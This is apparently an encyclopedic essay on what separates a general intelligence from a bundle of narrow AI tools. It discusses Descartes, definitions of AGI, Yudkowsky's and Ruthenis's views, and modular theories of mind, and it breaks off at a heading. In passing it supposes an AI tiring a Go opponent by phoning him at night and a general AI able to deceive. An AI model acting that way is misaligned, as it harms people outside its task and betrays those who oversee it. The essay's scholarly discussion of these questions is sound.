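# Artificial general intelligence versus narrow systems: what distinguishes a general mind from a bundle of specialised tools

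## The question and the Swiss Army knife comparison

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do mental work across many fields, as people do. Most AI systems of the last century did one job each, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Engineers can combine many such systems into one package, and people disagree about whether a large enough package would be a general intelligence, could grow into one, or would always lack something. Such a package resembles a Swiss Army knife, whose separate tools fold into one handle.

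The Giant Knife, made by the Swiss firm Wenger in 2007, has the most tools of any penknife, according to Guinness World Records' *Most tools on one penknife*. It weighs 1.345 kg and has 87 tools with 141 functions, including a laser pointer, a cigar cutter and a setter for bicycle-chain rivets. *The Swiss Army knife*, on the Swiss government's site About Switzerland, explains that calling someone "a real Swiss army knife" praises their adaptability. Strictly speaking, most of the knife's adaptability belongs to its owner. An 88th tool would let the knife do more jobs, but a person would still have to choose the right tool, see that a job needs the awl before the screwdriver, notice when a tool was missing, and make it.

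The owner's four contributions correspond to four abilities that a general intelligence would need and a set of tools may lack: choosing a tool, combining tools, making a new tool to order, and deciding which new tool to make.

The knife also shows a drawback of breadth. The philosopher Kilov (2026) points out in *Emergence is Overrated* that a pocketknife can get the cork out of a wine bottle, but never as well as a corkscrew, which is why so many pocketknives include one. The corkscrew's shape, however, makes it useless for nearly everything else.

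### A village chess festival

A tool, in the AI sense, is a procedure, program or trained model that does one kind of task. A narrow system is an AI system that performs one task, or a fixed family of tasks, and cannot extend itself to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ranking web search results and classifying animal species as examples. A system can be excellent at its task and still be narrow. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, could plan only legal moves on the board. A prank phone call in the middle of the night would have tired Lee and improved AlphaGo's chances, but GreaterWrong's *General intelligence* notes that AlphaGo had no model of phones or human psychology and no way to learn one.

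A bundle is a collection of narrow systems plus a router, which assigns each problem to one of them. The router can be as simple as an on-screen menu or as complex as another trained model.

Suppose a bundle contains a translator, a chess engine, a route planner and an image classifier, and a village council asks it to plan and run a chess festival. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels.

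Choosing a tool is easy when a request fits one. The router passes a letter in Polish to the translator, and a spectator's question about who stands better on board three to the chess engine. But if someone asks whether the hall is big enough, no tool in the bundle fits the question, and a router that can only choose must pick a wrong tool or give up.

The Polish letter is a request for directions from the railway station. Replying takes the translator, then the route planner, then the translator again, so the bundle now has to combine tools. A harder task is to work out who was winning a chess game after a child has knocked over the board and only a photograph of the position survives. If the classifier's labels include chess pieces, someone could cut the photograph into 64 squares, classify each one, write the results in the notation the engine reads, and run the engine on that position.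 The bundle has every tool this plan needs, but no part that could come up with the plan.

The council then orders a program to pair sixty players over seven rounds. Opponents should have similar scores, and nobody should meet the same opponent twice. Chess organisers call this a Swiss system. No sequence of the four tools can produce these pairings. But the conditions are clear, and anyone who can write programs can write this one and check its output against them.

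A problem that nobody had ordered a tool to solve spoils the first evening. The last bus leaves at half past six, the long games run past seven, and a third of the players have no way home. A small program that estimated when each round would end and compared that with the bus timetable would have prevented this. It would have been easier to write than the pairing program. It only needed someone to see, some weeks earlier, that it was worth writing, which takes the ability to decide which new tool to make.

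A general system can learn or work out how to do tasks nobody prepared it for, across many fields. People dispute whether any existing system fits that description, and the large language model (LLM) is the hard case. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. One network translates the letter, writes the pairing program and can also act as the router for other tools, so from the outside it does not look like a set of separate tools.

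Such systems can reasonably be called either general or specialised, so counting their tasks doesn't settle where they belong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for any model that can perform a variety of tasks. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt models of this kind to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier version of AlphaFold as its prime example of a specialist. Both descriptions are fair because the models can perform several tasks, all within one small area of biology.

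### Descartes's universal instrument

René Descartes contrasted one flexible instrument with many special parts in Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), more than 300 years before work on AI began, as Wheeler (2008) observes in *God's Machines*.

Descartes imagined a machine in the shape of a human body that copied human actions as closely as possible, and argued that two tests would always expose it. The first was conversation. The machine might utter words and even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence. The second was range of action. The machine might do several things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, because it acted only through the arrangement of its organs.

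Descartes justified the second test by arguing that reason is "a universal instrument, which can be used in all kinds of situations", while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. Because life presents so many different situations, he considered it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough organs to meet them all as reason does. Robert Stoothoff's translation, quoted in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, renders this phrase as impossible "for all practical purposes". The argument therefore leaves open the bare possibility of a machine with enough organs.

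Since many animals outdo people at one task and show no skill at others, Descartes concluded that animals have no reason at all. If their superior skill proved that they had minds, he argued, they would have more mind than people and would do better at everything. He compared them to a clock, which consists of wheels and springs yet keeps time more accurately than a person can. He also concluded that the human soul could not come from matter and that God must have created it separately.

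The remark about the clock still applies to a chess engine, whose strength at chess is no evidence of ability elsewhere. The premise about organs is weaker now. A clockwork figure needs new machinery for each new action, but a computer can run any number of programs on the same hardware, so the number of physical parts no longer sets the limit. The difficulty is now in the programs and in who or what writes them, which at the festival has so far been a human programmer.

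Conversation became the best-known test of machine intelligence. In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote the paper.

### Two meanings of "general"

The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to the older goal of broadly capable machines. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, recalls the term as an insult aimed at colleagues with more limited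 goals.

"General" in "artificial general intelligence" may mean that a system can do many things now, or that it can learn to do many things. People also mix these two meanings when they talk about human beings. An ordinary educated adult is general in the first sense because they can already plan, move about, reason abstractly and recognise objects, and in the second because they could have trained as a doctor or a plumber.

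Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis separates AI that can do tasks "out of the box" from AI that can learn to do them. The other is the scope of the tasks, for which they list four options:

- anything at all;
- anything important;
- anything humans can do;
- anything humans can do that is important.

OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI by performance, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses performance but covers a wider range of tasks, with AGI equalling or surpassing humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. GreaterWrong defines AGI by its ability to learn. On that definition, an AGI could master a huge variety of fields, including ones it knew nothing about when it was switched on.

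A bundle can score high on the axis of doing. Adding the pairing program and the bus checker lets the festival bundle do two more things, but it doesn't change the bundle's ability to learn, because the programmer did the learning. The choice of axis also affects measurement. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that testing for doing requires an ever-growing list of tasks, while a test for learning can measure how fast a system picks up a new one.

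Learning many fields would take very long if each had to be learned from scratch. Transfer occurs when learning one task improves performance on another, as when experience of running weddings helps someone run a chess festival. *Is generality just a bag of capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why transfer matters by comparing two imaginary systems. System A has 1,000 abilities and no transfer between them. System B has only 100, but they extend to fields slightly outside what it already knows. System A can do more at first. Which is more useful in the long run depends on whether each new field helps System B learn another that lies further out. If this chain stops early, System A may remain more useful.

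The same post raises a sceptical question about whether anything of value would be missing if separate narrow models supplied every specific ability that people want from AGI. The obvious answer is adaptability, but the post treats adaptability as one more of those specific abilities. That may be right about why people value generality. But making new tools and deciding which to make differ in kind from translation or chess, because they add further abilities.

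### What "general" does not mean

Capability is how much a system can do, and generality is how evenly that ability extends over kinds of task, so a general system need not be at human level. Humans are the textbook example of general intelligence, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual ranking, in which AI that succeeds only at a narrow range of tasks counts as subhuman even if it excels at them. A chess engine, for example, is far above human level in its one field. GreaterWrong allows that a mind could be weaker than a human one and still highly general, since people have specialised equipment for tasks such as throwing stones or outwitting rivals that a general learner might do without.

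General also does not mean perfect. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier problem. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a similar point in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. As Johnson reports for the university, they argue that no human knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so nobody should demand either of a machine. They also don't require a general intelligence to work like a brain or surpass humans. Their remaining criteria are breadth across fields and strong performance within them, and they conclude that current LLMs already qualify. This conclusion rests mainly on what LLMs can do, so someone who defines generality by learning could accept the evidence and still not call LLMs general.

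Consciousness is a separate question. Some philosophers hold that a machine without subjective experience only simulates intelligence, however well it performs. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that experience could form a third axis, but they leave it out because the objection comes with no test that could prove it wrong. The four abilities do not depend on the answer, since an organiser of the festival can succeed or fail at getting the players home whether or not it has subjective experience.

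### Four views

GreaterWrong describes general intelligence as a single central capacity that lets humans learn many fields for which evolution gave them no instincts. Some psychologists compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, holding that human intelligence is itself a set of mechanisms, each specialised for one kind of problem. Kilov argues that a system of millions of specialised modules could be a general intelligence without any unifying principle. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence, and that AI researchers should aim instead for fast adaptation to useful tasks.

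## The view that general intelligence is one capacity

The case for general intelligence as one capacity starts with a comparison of species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with honeycomb supports inside. This comparison opens *General intelligence*, an unsigned article on GreaterWrong that sets out the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The article came from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote in about 2015 to 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The bees and beavers also appear in a companion article, Yudkowsky's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

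### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and human brains are only about three times as large. Yet humans have learned to drive cars, do algebra, build skyscrapers and work out special relativity. Humans cannot have evolved an instinct for any of these, because their distant ancestors never had to do them and too little time has passed since people began doing them. On this view, some set of changes made humans better at learning in general, which led to their success in all these fields.

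*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the site If Anyone Builds It, uses the same reasoning. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, but neither could survive in the other's environment. Humans did not evolve to do either, yet they fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale in metal craft they designed.

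The supplement also illustrates what better learning might consist of. Alice and Beth each move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, and even begin to lay out the streets of another town. Alice has only a small bundle of routes, and learning a fourth would not help her find a fifth place.

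General intelligence can be one capacity and still have many parts. The GreaterWrong article allows for an unknown number of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, and other resources, including a bigger brain. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) had already described general intelligence as a system of interdependent processes, each specialised internally. The disagreement with people who see the mind as a Swiss Army knife is therefore about whether the important parts each serve one field or all serve many.

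The comparison is also between species, so it doesn't depend on the g factor, a statistical measure of people's tendency to perform similarly well across different mental tests.

Biologists are less sure that the human lead comes from a new capacity. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, describe an unresolved conflict between the hypothesis that primate minds consist of separately evolving modules and the hypothesis that they run on a single general process. *Evolution of general intelligence* reviews studies of rodents and primates whose results are consistent with general intelligence in those animals, but asks for further tests before anyone accepts that interpretation. It also favours a "cultural intelligence" explanation, in which young animals develop the skills they need through contact with others. If that is right, chimpanzees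 may already have some of the capacity, and part of the human lead comes from what people teach each other.

### Hidden subproblems

If humans outdo chimpanzees at many seemingly unrelated tasks, and evolution prepared humans for few of these, the tasks must have something in common. According to GreaterWrong's article, many different tasks require the same smaller pieces of mental work, or subproblems.

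Captaining a ship, working metal, fighting with a spear, and fighting with a sword all seem to involve long plans made up of shorter ones, which some theories assign to the cerebral cortex. All four also involve correcting movements as they happen, which theories assign to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A species in which both structures worked better would improve at all four jobs at once, though an ancient Greek who knew nothing about brains would have seen little in common between them. The article presents this as a deliberately crude illustration, since humans and chimpanzees differ in much more than two parts of the brain.

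Learning to fight with a spear does not teach anyone to use a sword and shield. Two skills can therefore rely on the same machinery without training in one improving the other, so a lack of transfer is only weak evidence that they rely on different machinery. A better sign of a common capacity is that the same person can learn either skill.

The article also argues that people probably underestimate how much tasks have in common. The differences between a ship and an anvil are easy to see, but the mental work common to making them is invisible without a theory of the brain. Learning about the cortex and cerebellum reveals more common ground than people had suspected. Much about general learning is still unknown, so future discoveries should reveal even more. According to the article, people who can foresee their opinion moving in a certain direction should change it now rather than wait for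 those discoveries.

That last step assumes that future discoveries will mostly point the same way, but some past discoveries in AI pointed the other way. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an older forum post, notes that programs without any general understanding beat people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In both cases, people found a specialised method for something they had associated with general intelligence. The GreaterWrong article itself warns that arguments about people's biases provide no data about the world.

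### Planning across fields

The article also describes general intelligence more precisely, as the ability to learn how things work in many fields and to plan within and across them. It calls this "cross-domain consequentialism", where consequentialism means choosing actions for their results, not the ethical theory of that name.

AlphaGo could not have telephoned Lee Sedol in the night to tire him. A general system with the goal of reaching a winning position on the board might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place phone calls. None of these facts is about Go, and the plan needs all of them together, since knowing how phones work doesn't help a system that knows nothing about sleep.

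Many other things affect the final position in a real game, including the programmers, the computers, the prize money, the opponent's pride and the car the opponent took to the match. A system that understands more of these causes has more ways to affect the result, some of which would be unwelcome.

The chess festival's bus problem has the same structure. Foreseeing that players would be stranded required both estimating when the long games would end, which takes knowledge of chess, and knowing when the last bus left. A bundle could contain a tool for each field and still miss the problem, because no part of it would combine the two pieces of information.

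### Blue cars and red cars

If two tasks share most of their subproblems, an AI that can do one can almost do the other. The GreaterWrong article applies this to a naive proposal to make AI safe by building one that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. That is like asking for a driver who can handle blue cars but not red ones. The two skills require nearly identical mental work, so designers would have to add something special to stop a driver of blue cars from driving red ones, and if that failed, the driver could handle both.

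Nobody can list in advance every road that a blue car will travel on, so a driver who can cope with all of them must have a skill broad enough for unfamiliar roads. That skill also covers red cars, even if, as an opponent might object, blue cars and red cars will be in different places and never meet exactly the same situations.

The example is easy because the two tasks are almost the same, but the article also gives cases where generality is unnecessary or useless. Tic-tac-toe does not require a general mind, and neither does superhuman Go, although some people had seriously predicted that it would.

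General intelligence does not help with reversing a hash. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Someone could choose a long random text, compute its hash, and write a tiny program that stores the text as the answer. If the hash function is secure, that program solves a problem that no mind in the physical universe could solve by thinking. Perfectly general intelligence is therefore impossible. Human learning can still be special, since humans can launch space probes and chimpanzees can't, even though neither can reverse a hash.

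The practical disagreements concern pairs of tasks somewhere in between, such as whether an AI could predict events very well without being close to acting on them, or be a superb engineer and understand little about people. According to the article, the answers depend on how far the tasks break down into the same subproblems, and on how well a general method solves them compared with a specialised one. The car example cannot settle either point for engineering and psychology, because that requires knowing what work each task involves.

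Game-playing programs give some evidence that some methods are more general than others. If Anyone Builds It contrasts Deep Blue, which could not play even checkers, a simpler game, with AlphaGo. A variant of AlphaGo's method broke records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games. The learning method worked across games, but engineers had to train it afresh for each one. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could fetch milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that generality comes in degrees and add that nobody yet has a mature theory of it.

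### The claim that generality is binary

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, defends a stronger position. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between". The post is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ruthenis agrees with Yudkowsky on much about alignment but does not claim to speak for him.

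Two analogies support the idea that an ability could be all or nothing. One is Turing-completeness. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A pocket calculator that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides is not Turing-complete, because no sequence of keys will make it sort a list of names. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is Turing-complete and can imitate any other computer. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot carry out some computations, however long it runs.

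The other analogy is probability theory. A few simple requirements for reasoning under uncertainty lead to a single set of rules, and reasoning that departs from them leads to serious errors. If intelligence were similar, there might be only one basic way to be general. The analogies suggest that this is possible, but a separate argument is needed to show that intelligence has such a structure.

Ruthenis draws that argument from how people think. People can represent any mathematical object, using pen and paper when their memory runs out. They also group details into larger units, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. These units follow their own rules, so a market, for example, does not behave like one big trader. Any mind must be smaller than the world that contains it, so it has to work with such summaries, and it can't know in advance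 what kind will come next. Ruthenis concludes that every general mind needs the ability to handle any new kind it meets.

One of Ruthenis's names for this ability is a "heuristics generator", a heuristic being a rule of thumb. Someone who had completely forgotten tic-tac-toe could hear the rules, think for an hour, and probably win easily against a machine that moves at random. They might play practice games in their head, but even before that they could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable. In the terms used for the festival, they make a new tool to order from a description, with no examples to learn from.

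Ruthenis distinguishes the moment when this mechanism forms from the moment when its effects become visible. Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations. A newly general AI might likewise devote little computing power to its general part, or its old habits might override that part. From outside, the AI would look like a very good narrow system. This distinction makes the binary claim more plausible, because the claim no longer implies an instant leap in performance, but also harder to test.

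### Language models as a tree of ready-made modules

Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models were narrow systems. The argument starts with a prompt that states that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. Models answered 2, although that name had almost certainly never appeared in their training data. They seemed to have learned something new from the prompt.

Ruthenis attributes this to a module for variables that training had already produced, with empty slots for the name and the value. The model only had to fill the slots. Modules for solving arithmetic equations, solving equations of any kind, and mathematical reasoning sit above this one, in that order. Other branches of the tree deal with philosophy, physics or literary analysis. If someone asks for Genghis Khan's thoughts on the meaning of life, the model combines what it has on Genghis Khan with what it has on thirteenth-century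 philosophy. There are so many possible combinations that at least one fits almost any request.

On this account, only training can add modules to the tree. It does so by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. Ruthenis concludes that language models have, in psychologists' terms, a wealth of crystallised intelligence, meaning stored knowledge and skill, but "zero fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. A language model would then be a bundle of specialised tools that is excellent at choosing which tool to use but cannot make new ones after training ends.

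Ruthenis accepts that a large enough tree could handle many unfamiliar problems. A system that has mastered a hundred board games may well manage the next one. In the limit, this could amount to full general intelligence, but Ruthenis expected it to require a prohibitive amount of computing and data, as would a table listing the answer to every possible question. Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already a weak general intelligence below 2%, but was only about 70% confident that existing training methods, or obvious changes to them, would fail to produce one.

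One commenter suggested that gradient descent itself could be the general intelligence, since it builds modules for a huge range of problems. Ruthenis answered that it does so only with human help. People choose the data and decide what counts as an error, and they have to do both again when the situation changes. A general system would also make these choices itself.

### Replies to the binary claim

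The commenter cfoster0 pressed Ruthenis on the comparison with Turing-completeness and traced the wider disagreement to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online in late 2008 about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities.

The objection is that Turing-completeness is a very low threshold. Ordinary computers reached it decades ago. Even Rule 110 meets it, and Rule 110 is just a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There is no higher threshold of this kind, and reaching this one doesn't help anyone find good programs. If generality works the same way, people, many animals and simple AI systems may have reached the threshold long ago, and everything that matters happens after that point.

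Ruthenis replied that general intelligence requires Turing-completeness but consists of something more, a method of planning that can immediately use any new concept the mind has formed. An animal that tries a new fruit learns what it is and whether it is good to eat in a single act, whereas a person can first form the concept from a description and then work out what to do with it.

According to cfoster0, AI research already had that combination in AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings. Practical approximations of AIXI had not brought a matching improvement in results, and better performance had come instead from many specific improvements. On this view, humans learn in much the same way as other animals but pulled ahead of them because language and culture let humans accumulate better concepts over generations.

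Ruthenis predicted that if no general capacity existed, there would be animals that people could not understand. Octopuses, for example, might carry out sequences of actions that reliably benefited them, for reasons no human could work out. Nobody has seen such a thing. But cfoster0 replied that nature did baffle people at first, and that they came to understand it slowly by pooling their observations and building better instruments. Another commenter objected that people may not notice what they cannot understand.

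By the end, Ruthenis held that "humans have language and culture" and "humans have the general capacity" amount to the same explanation, because language and culture require the capacity, while cfoster0 thought the first explanation was enough by itself. Ruthenis suggested that they would need mathematical models and experiments to get any further.

Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but still rejected the conclusion, arguing that qualities such as the breadth of what a system has learned may grow at the same steady rate just before and just after the threshold. Ruthenis answered that crossing the threshold would change how the system develops, because it could then build new concepts on its own earlier ones instead of waiting for outside feedback. The commenter agreed that such a loop could exist but said that others already do, such as better AI helping researchers to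 build better AI, and saw no reason to expect the new loop to be much stronger. Ruthenis replied that thinking can be faster than experimenting, and gave the example of programs that predict how proteins fold. These had outdone the best hand-designed methods, which suggests that existing data contain many discoveries nobody has yet made.

A geometric series shows how there could be a real threshold with a lot of growth before it. Suppose each new idea leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. One starting idea then yields 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas in total, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1.

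| *r* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an idea to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. At 1 the total grows without end, so 1 is a special point. But a system at 0.9 is already far more productive than one at 0.5, and a scale that scored both as zero would hide that. The commenter who proposed the series thought it equally strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, and Ruthenis did not reply to the comment.

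Ruthenis claimed that nobody could build a general AI able to engineer nanotechnology but unable to deceive. A commenter replied that mathematicians score higher than other people on tests of autistic traits, and that classic autism tests concern working out other people's false beliefs, so someone can be good at one and poor at the other. Ruthenis's "half-educated guess" was that autistic people may lack some automatic social responses but can use general reasoning to work out deliberately what others do without thinking. A general AI could make up for a missing skill in the same way. If so, removing one tool from a general mind would only slow it down, whereas a bundle of specialised tools would lose the ability completely.

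Other readers questioned the theory's foundations. One complained that the post cited blog posts that cited other blog posts, and compared it to a Jenga tower. Ruthenis maintained that the theory rested on evidence about human thought but had no list of studies to offer. Another reader tried to apply the binary test and kept switching between doubting that humans passed and concluding that most animals and language models did. This is a serious problem for the claim that every system falls clearly on one side or the other.

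### The claims about language models since 2023

Ruthenis supported the verdict on language models partly on the grounds that their ideas seemed stale and less creative than an average person's, and that they had produced no scientific breakthroughs. The claim about breakthroughs is out of date, since AI models have now solved long-open problems in mathematics.

This also makes the binary claim harder to defend. According to the 2023 post, an AI research assistant would either lack general intelligence and contribute nothing new, or have it and threaten human existence. Models that contribute new results while still serving as assistants don't fit easily into either group. Ruthenis had already offered a partial defence in the comments, arguing that a language model can draw on all of recorded knowledge at once, so it might connect an idea from physics with a fact from biology when no single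 person knew both, without inventing any new concept. That could explain some discoveries. But the more such discoveries there are, the more a system without general intelligence can achieve, and the post described such systems as incapable of anything truly transformative.

Commenters disputed from the start that models have "zero fluid intelligence". They pointed to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and one predicted that good tests would find a modest amount of fluid intelligence that grew gradually. Ruthenis thought the studies of in-context learning probably did not show what they seemed to. A small but reliable ability to solve unfamiliar problems would refute "zero", but not the weaker claim that models rely mostly on stored skills.

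It is harder to say whether larger versions of the 2023 models would have become general, because developers also changed how the models worked. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, calls OpenAI's o1 and o3 the first reasoning models. They work through a problem at length before answering. Ruthenis had expected AGI to need a breakthrough comparable to the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but allowed that some "stupidly simple tweak" might be enough. So even if later models became general, that would not show that scale alone was enough.

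80,000 Hours reports that doubt that AGI would arrive soon spread in 2025, but that in early 2026 many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. These forecasts are not evidence about whether a model can grow new modules.

In early 2025, Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that no known line of progress would be enough to reach AGI. That September, in a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), Ruthenis was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever", but gave a chance of about 20% to a group of outcomes that included language models becoming a transformative technology. Unless that 20% is simply the chance of being wrong about AGI, it allows for a technology that transforms the world without general intelligence, which the 2023 post had ruled out.

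## The view that the human mind is a set of specialised mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists study the mind as a product of natural selection. Many of them think people are versatile because they have many mental mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve one kind of problem, rather than a general capacity. William James, a founder of American psychology, suggested something similar in 1890. He argued that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, which they fail to notice because the instincts work so well. This contradicted the view, still common today, that animals act on instinct and humans on reason.

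Massive modularity is the thesis that most or all of the mind, including the parts that reason and make decisions, consists of specialised mechanisms that psychologists call modules. Its best-known defenders have been the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, list possible modules for recognising faces, learning grammar, making friends, looking after children and much else. They suggest that a mind that kept gaining such modules would solve a wider range of problems and come to resemble a human one. If they are right, human general intelligence is itself a kind of bundle of specialised mechanisms.

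### How the knife entered psychology

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, explain that different problems need different mechanisms, just as cutting planks needs a saw rather than a screwdriver. The body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons, and they expect the mind to be specialised in the same way. If a woman chose a mate with the circuits she uses for choosing food, for example, she might choose badly.

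In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) point out that a cup will not open a wine bottle and a corkscrew is no good to drink from. They compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, which copes with many situations because it has many components, each well designed for a different problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* credits the comparison to a 1994 work by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had commented on a draft of Cosmides and Tooby's article, so it is hard to say who thought of it first, and someone else may have used it earlier. Cosmides went on using the comparison, and in Times Higher Education's *Whole in one* the knife illustrates the power of specialised designs in one neat package.

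The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in 1992 that there is no general problem solver because "there is no such thing as a general problem". General Problem Solver was also the name of an AI program of the late 1950s. Researchers later proved a related result about search methods, the no-free-lunch theorem. Symons was right that animals face only particular problems, such as finding water or escaping a leopard, but these problems can have parts in common. A good memory for places helps an animal find water, escape a leopard and get home.

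### The argument that a purely general mind could not have evolved

Psychologists call a mechanism domain-general if it applies the same method to many kinds of problem, and domain-specific if it suits only one kind. Cosmides and Tooby thought that most twentieth-century social scientists had assumed the mind has a few domain-general mechanisms, such as learning and imitation, and no built-in knowledge of any subject.

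Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that a purely general mind could never have evolved. Human ancestors must have solved certain problems, including finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators, or nobody would be alive today. If there is even one of these problems that a purely general mind could not solve, then humans do not have such a mind.

Part of the argument is that specialised mechanisms are more efficient. A mechanism with many jobs must make compromises that a mechanism with one job can avoid, so natural selection should usually replace a general mechanism with several specialised ones. Vervet monkeys, for example, have three main predators and a different alarm call for each. They climb a tree when they hear the leopard call, look up or dive into the bushes when they hear the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and look into the grass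 when they hear the snake call. A single call for every danger would be worse, because the listeners wouldn't know how to respond.

The calls show that vervets need three different responses, but one mechanism could have produced all three, just as a dog can learn to sit, stay and fetch through the same kind of training.

#### Different standards of error

Anyone who learns by trial and error needs a way to recognise errors, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single standard would have worked for human ancestors. Having sex with close relatives is an error because the children are more likely to be unhealthy. If a general learner somehow discovered this and concluded that it should avoid relatives, it would also stop helping them, which is another error. In trade, the error is to give something up and receive nothing in return. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs as many specialised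 mechanisms as there are fields with incompatible standards of success.

This is a strong argument for several standards, but one reasoner could still use them all. A person can use the same planning ability to look for food and to look for a spouse, although the two searches have different aims.

In 1998, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro and the psychologist William Epstein made a similar objection using the example of a screwdriver, which can both drive a screw in and take it out. Tooby and Cosmides (1998), in *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, replied that the example leaves out whatever decides which way to turn the screwdriver, and that this part must distinguish between the two jobs. The reply is fair, and it also applies to the Swiss Army knife, which needs someone to decide which blade to open.

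#### Facts that nobody can observe in one lifetime

Some useful facts only become apparent over many generations. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a tendency to help relatives can spread through a population. It can do so if

*C* < *rB*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Both cost and benefit are measured in effects on reproduction. For full siblings, *r* is ½.

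A sister cannot see whether she has helped her brother by the right amount, because that depends on how many descendants each of them leaves. Her family's advice is also unreliable. Her brother gains most if she helps too much, and their mother is equally related to both children, so evolution should have led both the brother and the mother to ask for more help than Hamilton's rule recommends to the sister. The three therefore differ on how large the brother's benefit must be to justify a given cost to the sister.

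| Family member | Favours helping if | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Sister | *C* < ½*B* | 8 |
| Mother | *C* < *B* | 4 |
| Brother | ½*C* < *B* | 2 |

If the benefit is 6, both the mother and the brother would urge the sister to help, even though helping goes against her own reproductive interests. Natural selection can still produce the right tendency, because over thousands of generations people whose tendencies are closer to the rule leave more descendants.

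Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, give the example of plant toxins that are harmless to adults but can damage an embryo. A woman eats thousands of different substances, and pregnancies fail for many reasons, so she could hardly trace a failed pregnancy to a particular food herself. They argue that nausea in early pregnancy is a specialised defence that makes her avoid risky foods when the embryo is most vulnerable.

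People can also learn from their culture facts that nobody could discover alone. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, points out that people often rely on what their culture passes down without being able to test it. A tradition of avoiding certain foods could therefore protect an embryo even if no one knew why. Culture is a less promising explanation of how people come to help relatives, since those who teach a child the rule have their own interest in it.

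#### Too many possibilities

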